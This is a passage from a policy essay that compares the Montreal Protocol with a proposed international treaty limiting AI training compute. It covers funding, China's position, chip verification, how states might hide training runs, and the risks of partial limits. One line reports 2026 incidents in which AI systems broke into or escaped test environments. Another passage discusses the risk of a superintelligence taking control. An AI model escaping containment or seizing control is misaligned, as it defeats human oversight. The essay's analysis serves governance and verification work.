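World output is now about $115 trillion a year, so payments would begin at a profit of about $115 billion. Anthropic, with yearly sales of about $65 billion, would owe nothing even if every dollar were profit. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe 1 percent of the $85 billion above that threshold, or $850 million, which is close to the ozone fund's current three-year budget. The clause would raise a great deal of money if AI became a large part of the world economy, but very little in the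 early years, when a treaty would need countries to sign.

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and affordable computing power. Its $3 billion target is more than twelve times the ozone fund's first budget, though donors would contribute voluntarily.

Neither plan would require recipients to limit training. The proposals that would require limits are vaguer about payment. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, keep the means of building it away from states that don't regulate it, and share the benefits with the rest, especially poorer countries. The Multinational AGI Consortium would distribute its benefits fairly among states that gave up their own advanced AI development. Neither proposal sets a budget or a formula.

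This gap resembles the 1987 version of Article 5, which also promised help without stating an amount. China and India joined after the amount was set and they had a vote on how to spend it. Governments that have watched rich countries pay late may reasonably want both before joining an AI agreement.

A compute treaty could also copy the clause that makes developing countries' compliance depend on the funding they receive. The risk would be small for a country with no large data centres, which couldn't train a frontier model even if it were released from its limits. But a country that hosts tens of thousands of chips could use a missed payment from donors as an excuse to open a prohibited cluster. It would be safer to let a shortfall suspend the country's other duties, such as financial contributions, but never its duty to admit inspectors.

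### China as a rival near the frontier

The Montreal Protocol could safely give China extra time because China was behind developed countries and used little of the controlled chemicals. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese AI models had trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

If American developers stopped at a cap while China had a grace period, Chinese developers would reach the cap in about seven months at that pace, and then pass it. A ten-year delay like the one in Article 5 would be 17 times as long as that gap. Even a one-year delay would probably let China take the lead, and the United States would have no reason to sign.

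The estimate is uncertain because it compares released models on public benchmarks, and American companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might slow down once there was nobody ahead to copy. But even if the true gap were two years, a grace period long enough to be useful would use up most of it.

China may not insist on special treatment as a developing country in a compute treaty. In September 2025 it announced that it would no longer seek such treatment in new negotiations at the World Trade Organization. It also presents itself as a source of AI help for poorer countries, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It could plausibly be a donor under the treaty instead.

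Money would not persuade China to accept limits on frontier AI. The $40 million added to the ozone fund for China in 1991 paid for conversions away from ozone-depleting chemicals when the country was poor. All the money the fund had collected by late 2023 is less than 1 percent of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026, mostly in data centres.

China would probably want the United States to accept the same limit on the same day, with inspectors in American data centres as well as Chinese ones. The United States could add relief from chip controls for permitted uses, or an equal say in any body that changes the cap. These offers are harder to make than a grant, because each would reduce the United States' lead or its freedom of action. Under the Montreal Protocol, China and India could also watch the Fund's money arrive in stages and complain if it didn't. An American promise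 to stop training large models would be useless to China unless China could check it from the first day.

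## Reporting, inspection and breaches

A compute treaty between rivals would need checks from its first day, but the Montreal Protocol began with almost none. Governments reported their own figures, and nobody had the right to inspect a factory. The arrangement worked fairly well, partly because most breaches came from a lack of money and partly because CFCs leave evidence in the air that a government can't falsify.

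### Yearly figures and a committee of ten

Article 7 requires every party to report, within nine months of the end of each year, how much of each listed chemical it produced, imported and exported. The secretariat works out weighted totals and compares them with the limits. It has no inspectors, so it depends on what ministries collect from factories and customs offices. Its main cross-check is to compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

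Many developing countries reported late or not at all in the early years, often because no official had ever counted ozone-depleting chemicals. The Multilateral Fund paid for small national ozone offices to do this. In 1994, the parties decided that a developing country could lose its extra time to comply if it kept failing to report its baseline.

The 1987 text left open what would happen to a country that broke the limits. The parties agreed on an interim procedure in London and a permanent one in Copenhagen. It centres on the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that the parties elect for two-year terms. A case can reach the committee in three ways:

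- another party complains
- the secretariat notices a problem in the country's data
- the country itself reports that it can't comply despite its best efforts

The committee looks for a friendly settlement, usually a plan with yearly targets, and the meeting of the parties decides whether to adopt it. Committee members can gather facts inside a country only if its government invites them. The agreed list of responses starts with help, such as money, technology and training in data collection, and moves on to formal cautions. The last resort is to suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including those on trade and funding, which could expose it to much the same trade bans as a country outside the treaty.

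Offering help first to governments that fell short gave them a reason to admit their problems early, but this approach would suit AI less well. A government that misses a CFC deadline often can't afford new equipment, whereas not starting a training run costs nothing up front. A government that exceeded a compute limit would almost certainly have done so by choice, and technical assistance wouldn't change its mind.

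### Russia and the smugglers

Russia committed the largest breach of the 1996 deadline. The Soviet economy had collapsed, seven plants were still making ozone-depleting chemicals, and the factories that used them couldn't afford to convert. In May 1995 Russia told the parties that it and several neighbours, including Belarus and Ukraine, would miss the deadline, and asked for more time. As industrial countries, they didn't qualify for the Multilateral Fund.

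At their Vienna meeting that December, the parties refused a general extension. They asked for phaseout plans and yearly data, and tied grants from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, to them. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals to a group of former Soviet states, over Russia's objection.

Russia reported consuming roughly 12,000 weighted tonnes in 1996, compared with about 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. The Global Environment Facility provided about $60 million, and ten governments pledged another $19 million, to close Russia's seven plants. Production stopped at the end of 2000, five years late. The parties agreed on similar plans with other former Soviet states, including Lithuania and Uzbekistan.

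The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, because Russian consumption had already fallen by nearly nine-tenths, mostly through economic collapse.

The breach also fed a black market. American garages could still legally buy CFC-12 for older car air conditioners if it was recycled or from old stocks, so smugglers passed off new gas as recycled. They also avoided a federal tax, which was $5.35 a pound (about $11,800 a tonne) in 1995. Estimates for the mid-1990s put illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide. For a time, customs officers in Miami ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among smuggled goods.

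The parties responded to smuggling with the Montreal Amendment of 1997, which requires a licence for every import and export of the listed chemicals. Licences made false paperwork easier to spot, though smuggling probably faded mainly because the old cars that used the chemicals wore out.

### How the air exposed a false report

Factories once used CFC-11 to blow insulating foam. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of it. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, so scientists expected emissions to keep falling slowly.

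They could check, because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and winds mix it around the world within a year or two. A few remote stations, such as those in Hawaii and at the South Pole, are enough to estimate the world total. The calculation rearranges the earlier formula for the stock of gas in the air:

emissions = yearly change in stock + (stock ÷ lifetime)

The atmosphere held about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11 with a lifetime of 52 years, so about 100,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the stock fell by 45,000 tonnes a year, factories and leaks must have been adding 55,000, and if it fell by only 30,000, they must have been adding 70,000.

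In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012. Leaks from old buildings were unlikely to have grown that fast, and other gases in air samples from Hawaii pointed to new production in eastern Asia.

That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported from its own inquiries that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

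In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 readings at the stations jumped above the background level when air arrived from the Chinese mainland, and the team used weather models to work out where that air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Most of the increase in eastern China came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

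China inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. World emissions fell from an average of about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, close to the level before the rise. The pressure on China came mostly from published measurements and other governments' questions at meetings, not from the formal non-compliance procedure.

However, tracing the rise through air measurements was slow, and the paper that located its main source came about six years after the rise began. Nobody has located the sources of the rest with the same confidence, because many industrial regions have no monitoring station downwind.

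### What computing gives away

Outsiders would have no similar way to estimate the world's training compute. Arms control has usually depended on physical signals too. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that had identical first stages. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. A model's weights have no such physical signal to show how the model will behave.

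Training does use electricity and give off heat. *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 War on the Rocks article on lessons from arms control, calls compute monitoring "moderately transparent" because data centres and their power supplies are visible. The table compares the earlier example of a frontier training run with the 290-chip cluster that could reach the drafts' ban threshold in the same time. It assumes each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

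| | 25,000 chips | 290 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in 100 days | 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Power | 35 megawatts | 0.4 megawatts |
| American homes using the same power | about 29,000 | about 340 |

A satellite could help find the larger site. The smaller one would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

Power use also says little about what the chips are doing, since serving customers can take as much electricity as training a model. Inspectors would therefore need records of the work done at each site, and some way to test them. The basic sum is simple:

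unverified compute = total chip-hours − chip-hours that inspectors have confirmed

The 25,000 chips provide 60 million chip-hours in 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1.2 percent of the total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for almost 99 percent of the site's chip-hours.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to making models more capable. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think more auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. That might be enough to show that a company had moved half its chips from research to serving customers. At the 25,000-chip site, the same error would be enough to hide a run five times as large as the drafts would allow.

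### What two studies found ready

Scher and colleagues call verification a key part of their draft treaty because the parties don't trust each other. They would verify the limits on training mainly by tracking chips. Two studies examine in detail whether that could work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments want to cooperate but that some will use a state's full resources to cheat. Its first step is to locate the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits.

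Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers around the world, and the servers would time the replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves which chip is answering, and Scher and Thiergart say today's chips would probably need stronger protection for that key.

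Inspectors must then show that the chips they know about aren't doing a large training run. They could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but nobody has built one. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of updates is about 200 gigabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a customer is about six kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. Such groups could serve customers but would be inefficient at training a large model together.

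Another option is a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. One version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Most of the other methods need years of research first.

The other study is a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of them at RAND, an American research organisation. After interviewing 18 experts, they describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others:

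- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with re-running some of the work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The last three rely on people and need relatively little preparation. A secret project might employ hundreds of engineers, any of whom could talk. But it is hard to know how well these methods work against a government that picks loyal staff and threatens the others. Such a government could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

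| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Visits, chip counts and cameras, if governments allow access | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work |
| Needs development | Secure location reports, trusted data centres, add-on processors | Data taps, sensors, trusted clusters, better chip security |
| Time needed | Years for most methods; under two years for one add-on processor | No dates, but a list of unsolved problems |

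Both studies conclude that governments could eventually verify an agreement, but they cover projects of different sizes. Baker and colleagues consider work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for 90 days would do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speeds used above, six times the drafts' threshold for a ban. The verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose would therefore suit a ceiling near today's frontier reasonably well but a ceiling of 10²⁴ poorly. Scher and Thiergart recognise this difficulty and say that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because developers can split a training run between sites.

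In a March 2026 summary of the mechanisms, MIRI still warned that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states, and that AI capabilities were growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### How much inspection is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two countries discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that summer left underground tests legal.

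War on the Rocks uses this case to argue that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. Every extra visit was also a chance to spy. The article suggests that AI will make this worse, because better monitoring tools reveal more of a rival's secrets as well as its violations. A government might then allow less access, leaving more doubt for opponents of the treaty to exploit.

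Several researchers hope that technology can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report, proposes installing special-purpose devices in data centres, along with a jointly verified centre that could check their data without revealing it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Chinese and American engineers who suspect each other's hardware would have to be convinced that these tools work.

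Work on verification is cheap compared with the chips it would monitor. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they still want governments to speed up this work. That seems right, because even a government that never signs a treaty could use much of the technology to enforce its own laws.

### Chips already sold

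The Montreal Protocol limited new supply and mostly left existing CFCs alone. People kept their refrigerators, and garages used up old stocks. This was tolerable because a tonne of CFCs can escape only once, so a hidden store of 1,000 tonnes can do at most 1,000 tonnes' worth of damage.

A chip can be used repeatedly. At the speeds used above, a hidden store of 1,000 chips would do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the threshold in the drafts' ban, and the owner could start another run the next day. If algorithmic progress tripled efficiency each year, a chip would also do 27 times as much effective work per hour after three years. Chips fail, and newer ones are faster, but old ones would be worth keeping under a treaty that restricted new chips.

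A treaty that counted only new chips would miss the millions that companies have already installed. Even if there were only five million, which is probably too low, a group of 290 would be about one chip in 17,000, and a first inventory is unlikely to be that accurate. An inventory based on customs forms and company accounts might find nearly all the chips and still miss enough for a banned run.

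Some chips have also gone where their makers weren't allowed to send them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips ran for 100 days, as in the earlier example, they would do nearly 500 times the compute the drafts would allow in one run. The estimate is very uncertain, but even its lower end is far more than the 290 chips that would reach the limit in that time.

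Scher and Thiergart accordingly list tracking existing chips among the jobs that governments need to start early. Sales records would help, because so few companies make the best chips:

missing chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips confirmed destroyed

Checking a government's declared chips against sales figures is probably the closest AI equivalent to measuring ozone-depleting gases in the air, since the sales figures come from someone other than that government. This would work well for Nvidia's chips, but much less well for chips that Huawei designs and sells inside China, where outsiders would need access to the factories.

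### Whether self-reporting could be a start

Mostafa Tolba of UNEP described the Montreal Protocol as a "start and strengthen" agreement. In The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*, supporters of the agreement recall him explaining that governments began with limited cuts and accepted harder ones as experience gave them confidence. That experience included data that governments reported themselves.

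Recent writers on AI disagree about how much trust a first agreement would need. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), holds that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But in her account, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and self-reporting alone gives little such confidence.

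The main difference from ozone is how much a country's deception could harm the others. If a country hid 10,000 tonnes of CFCs, its factories made some money and the ozone layer recovered slightly later, but honest countries were no weaker. Hiding a large training run might give a country a lasting military or economic lead over those that had stopped. Other countries might also discover the run too late to matter, because nobody can take back what a developer has learned from it.

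Self-reporting could still support a more modest agreement. A War on the Rocks article considers a deal in which the United States and China, to avoid surprises, would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor those runs, with no cap on either side. According to the article, a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to join. But a false declaration would do less harm than under a cap, because the other side would still be training its own models.

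American companies have begun a form of self-policing. The six that signed the White House accord have agreed to form internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The accord can't reassure Beijing, because the companies hire the auditors themselves and China isn't involved, but it could produce the kind of records that inspectors would later need.

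A treaty between governments that distrust each other could probably begin with self-reported chip inventories and declarations of large runs, as long as its ceiling was high enough that hiding a run gained little. A strict ban at 10²⁴ FLOP could not, because a few hundred undeclared chips would be enough to break it. Governments that wanted the stricter limit would need inspectors inside data centres when it took effect, and would do well to set the date of the first visits in the original treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, atmospheric measurements could eventually expose a false report, but an AI treaty would have to rely on inspections for that.

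## Whether a partial limit leads to a full one or replaces it

Rival governments could start with self-reported chip counts and a high ceiling on training runs, but that would satisfy few people who fear advanced AI. Some would still welcome it as a step towards a worldwide halt. Others expect governments to sign a mild treaty, announce that they have dealt with the danger and go no further. American officials had much the same argument about ozone in 1987.

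### What people expected of the half cut

In April 1987, experts from more than 30 countries agreed in principle to freeze CFC emissions in 1990 and cut them by 20 percent by 1992. The American experts thought this was too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

The United States had asked for a 95 percent cut, but its government was divided over anything beyond 20 percent. According to the National Security Archive's declassified history of the dispute, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the EPA and the State Department argued that a 20 percent treaty would in some ways be "worse than no treaty at all", because it would give governments a "false sense of having taken sufficient action". The Interior Department and the budget office opposed the second cut, to 50 percent, as did the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union. In June 1987 President Reagan sided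 with the EPA and the State Department.

After securing the 50 percent cut, American officials did not describe it as a first step toward a phaseout. EPA administrator Lee Thomas, who had called for a 95 percent cut two years earlier, said new research had convinced him that halving CFCs would keep ozone at its current level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. A law review article, Gallagher (1991), also describes predictions that the 1987 limits would roughly preserve the status quo. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP was less hopeful. He expected the world to lose at least another 2 percent of its ozone over the next century even if the treaty worked, according to Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air*.

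David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the treaty "a half step" in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. He calculated that exemptions for developing countries and extra production allowed for exports would reduce the real cut to 35 percent. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists who first linked CFCs to ozone loss, wanted a 95 percent cut soon. The other, Mario Molina, expected the case for much deeper cuts to grow stronger in the near future.

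Molina was right within six months. After the Ozone Trends Panel reported in March 1988, scientists and environmentalists called for a new negotiation. But only Mexico had ratified the treaty by then, and officials feared that reopening the text would drive away undecided countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Depletion Greater Than Thought* reported that Peter Usher of UNEP advised against "tinkering with the protocol before it is ratified". So the half cut did hinder a stricter one for about a year, because people who wanted a phaseout had to protect the weaker treaty first.

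In March 1989, soon after the treaty took effect, 112 nations met in London and failed to agree on what the new findings meant for the protocol. At the parties' first official meeting, in Helsinki that May, more than 80 governments agreed in principle to end CFC use by 2000. Some of them had not joined the treaty, so membership doesn't fully explain the agreement. Gallagher quotes Tolba admitting that the Montreal deal now seemed "a modest one" and that negotiators would have drawn up a much stronger treaty if they had known in 1987 what they knew in 1989.

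Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the negotiators had designed the protocol to change as they learned more. He also conceded that the phaseout came faster than any of them could have dreamed (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). He was describing his own work 18 years later, but the review dates and voting rules in the 1987 text support his account of the design. The negotiators had allowed for being wrong, but they had not planned to reach zero within a decade.

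### The Partial Test Ban

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal because they couldn't agree on inspections, but they promised in the preamble to keep negotiating towards an end to all nuclear tests. A comprehensive treaty followed only in 1996. It still isn't in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not.

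After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, testing moved underground. To win over his military chiefs and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the main thing people had protested about. The protest movement then lost momentum, although the arms race that worried arms controllers continued. The treaty still allowed underground tests, but CFC producers had no equivalent option, because a tonne of CFCs did the same damage wherever it was made.

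Any amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty needed the support of all three original members, so the nuclear powers could not be outvoted. When the other parties held a conference in 1991 to turn the treaty into a complete ban, American and British opposition was enough to defeat the idea.

Blaming the partial ban for the whole delay would be unfair. Talks on a complete ban had already stalled when the three governments settled for a partial one, so the alternative may have been no treaty at all. The partial ban also reduced fallout, which was worthwhile in itself.

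### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States signed but never ratified, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia refused targets in the second round, which covered less than 15 percent of world emissions and took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

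The Montreal Protocol only gave developing countries extra time, whereas Kyoto set no limits for them and no date for accepting any. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against such an exemption before the Kyoto talks began.

| | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to a stricter limit | Two-thirds of parties voting, which binds everyone | A majority that includes all three original members | Each country, for its own target |
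| What happens after the first limit | A further cut by default, with regular reviews | More negotiation | A new round of negotiation |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade bans | None | None |
| Ways to replace what the treaty limits | Substitutes on sale within a few years | Underground tests | Few cheap replacements for fossil fuels in 1997 |

The other two treaties thus lacked the Montreal features that did most to make tightening easy. But they also dealt with nuclear weapons and the world's energy supply, which governments cared about far more than CFCs. With so few cases, we can't tell how much of the difference in outcomes came from the rules and how much from the stakes.

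Even if the three treaties were a random sample, one success in three would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. They weren't chosen at random, and a writer who chose Europe's sulphur pollution agreements instead could count another success, since a 30 percent cut agreed in 1985 was followed by stricter limits in 1994.

People have tried to copy Montreal before. Meadows (1987) wrote within weeks of the signing that its procedures could help with other environmental problems. In London in 1990, the British minister Chris Patten called the ozone agreement "the model" for future environmental diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), and governments were already turning to global warming. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* quotes Al Gore's prediction that many of Montreal's innovations would be "directly applicable" to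 a greenhouse gas treaty. Lieberman wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the Kyoto Protocol, but his description of its supporters' hopes seems fair. Kyoto still lacked Montreal's most useful rules.

Success at Montreal was not inevitable either, as a HuffPost commentary on Benedick's book points out. Benedick thought few gamblers would have bet on it when the talks began.

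### How a partial AI limit could help

The best argument for starting with a partial limit is that it gives governments a forum and a treaty to amend. If alarming evidence about AI arrived next year, they could respond much faster through a treaty with a secretariat, agreed definitions and a scheduled meeting than by negotiating a new one. The months before the 1990 London meeting support this, because the parties already had an adjustment procedure and, for CFCs, had to negotiate only the schedule.

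A mild AI limit would also produce a chip inventory and give countries practice inspecting each other's data centres. Both would be useful under a stricter limit, and they are much easier to develop while little depends on them.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for something similar, an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Governments could build the means to slow development without first agreeing on when to use it.

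In a note to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's researchers, who want a halt, say that worried governments might prefer smaller steps that allow AI research to continue but keep open the option of stopping it later. They advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. But their technical team is working on proposals for governments that choose smaller steps anyway.

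A partial limit could also buy time for safety research. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times today's effective compute. The wait is:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

On the figures used earlier, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year without a limit and 3-fold if governments freeze the size of training runs. With the freeze, the danger would arrive after 4.2 years instead of 1.8, giving safety researchers about 2.4 extra years, provided that the estimate of the threshold is right and the freeze doesn't lead companies to find better methods faster.

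It is unclear whether researchers would use a pause well. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs did not stop, so nobody knows what six months would have achieved. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, which is a much smaller test of the same idea.

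### How a partial AI limit could get in the way

The EPA's worry about a "false sense" of action applies at least as well to AI. If the United States and China signed a treaty with a compute threshold that no company was close to reaching, their leaders could still call it historic, because most voters would never read the threshold.

The test ban suggests that a partial AI treaty could weaken the case for a full one. The AI incidents that alarmed people in 2026 were mostly break-ins and escapes from test environments. If a treaty required better containment, these incidents might become rarer while models kept growing more capable. Governments would then have dealt with the incidents, as the test ban dealt with fallout, and people who wanted to limit capability itself would have lost much of their audience. Ozone campaigners were luckier politically, because new evidence soon after the signing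 showed that the damage was worse.

Andrea Miotti, who drafted a treaty for a global compute cap in 2023, now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, welcomes calls to pace AI development but thinks they don't go far enough. He wants licensing, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous work, especially AI that improves itself (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

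A second objection concerns chips. If a treaty capped training runs but let companies keep buying chips to serve customers, they would have a growing stockpile on the day the cap ended. They could also use every improvement in methods made in the meantime. OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2023, when it preferred reaching advanced AI sooner and more gradually, partly because fewer spare chips would have piled up. The possible jump is:

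jump in effective compute = (yearly growth in chips × yearly gain from methods)^years

The table assumes that the chip stock doubles every year, that methods improve threefold, and that a company devotes the same share of its chips to its largest run as before. The last column assumes that the stock of chips that can train models does not grow.

| Length of the cap | Chip stock keeps doubling | No growth in training chips |
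|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6× | 3× |
| 2 years | 36× | 9× |
| 5 years | 7,776× | 243× |

These figures are probably too high, because methods may improve more slowly if researchers can't learn from larger training runs. But the gap between the columns shows why some proposals limit chips as well as training. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that for about ten years manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models efficiently but can't perform some of the operations that training needs. Wesley Holliday, a philosophy professor at Berkeley and one of the researchers, writes in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models.

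This would shrink the stockpile problem without cutting off customers. Inspectors would still have to watch the training chips that companies already own. A complete halt would face the same danger if chip production continued, so the objection applies to any treaty that ignores chips, whatever limit it sets.

The third objection is that a limit would help whoever stayed outside it. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A limit in only one country would not answer this objection, but a treaty that included both the United States and China largely would, since other countries are further behind and depend on imported chips. Lee Thomas had a related worry in 1987, that if the EPA imposed limits by itself, other governments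 might decide they didn't need to join the ozone treaty.

### Damage that heals and damage that might not

Governments had time to correct a weak first limit on ozone-depleting chemicals. Chlorine in the stratosphere kept rising until the late 1990s. Under the 1987 terms, even if every country had complied, it would have risen from 3 parts per billion around 1990 to about 9 by 2050 and 12 by 2100, according to a projection in Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*.

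In 1988 Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, warned that nobody knew how to restore a destroyed ozone layer. People still can't put ozone back, but sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen, so the layer repairs itself as chlorine declines. The delay meant more ultraviolet light for decades, and some people will have developed skin cancer because of it, but the layer could still recover.

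According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. The ozone hole appeared unexpectedly once chlorine passed 2 parts per billion. Scientists concluded that chlorine would have to fall back to about that level for the hole to close. Governments learned of the threshold only after it had been crossed, but the damage could still be reversed.

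People who want a halt to frontier AI believe that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone or take control permanently, so they don't expect a second chance. MIRI's annotated draft holds that nobody can be allowed to build one "even once". It compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. Many people consider that record a success, but in MIRI's view a single exception for superintelligence could be fatal.

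That belief doesn't automatically rule out partial limits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without any limit the chance of an irreversible disaster is 5 percent a year, and that governments would agree to a halt after four years:

chance of reaching the halt safely = (1 − yearly risk)^years = 0.95⁴ = 81 percent

A partial limit might lower the yearly risk but also ease the pressure for a halt, so that the halt comes later. The table shows how late the halt could come before the partial limit did more harm than good.

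| Yearly risk under the partial limit | Latest date for the halt |
|---|---|
| 4% | 5 years |
| 3% | 6.7 years |
| 2.5% | 8.1 years |
| 1% | 20 years |

A limit that reduced the risk to 4 percent would be worthwhile only if it delayed the halt by no more than one year, while one that reduced the risk to 1 percent could delay the halt by up to 16 years and still be worthwhile. The table overstates the benefit of partial limits, because a fixed ceiling would protect less each year as methods improved.

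Whether to accept a partial limit depends on whether a halt is coming anyway. Someone who thinks public alarm is about to force a halt has good reason to reject a weak substitute. If governments would otherwise never agree to a halt, a partial limit can't delay one, and any reduction in risk is a gain. We can't tell from the Montreal Protocol which is true for AI, but governments' positions in 2026 make it look more likely, for now, that they wouldn't agree to a halt.

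### Where governments stood in late November 2026

No government had accepted an international ceiling on training, even a generous one. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the White House accord that six American companies signed in September as voluntary and consisting mainly of self-regulation. At the UN that month, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In November he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

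Some members of Congress want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

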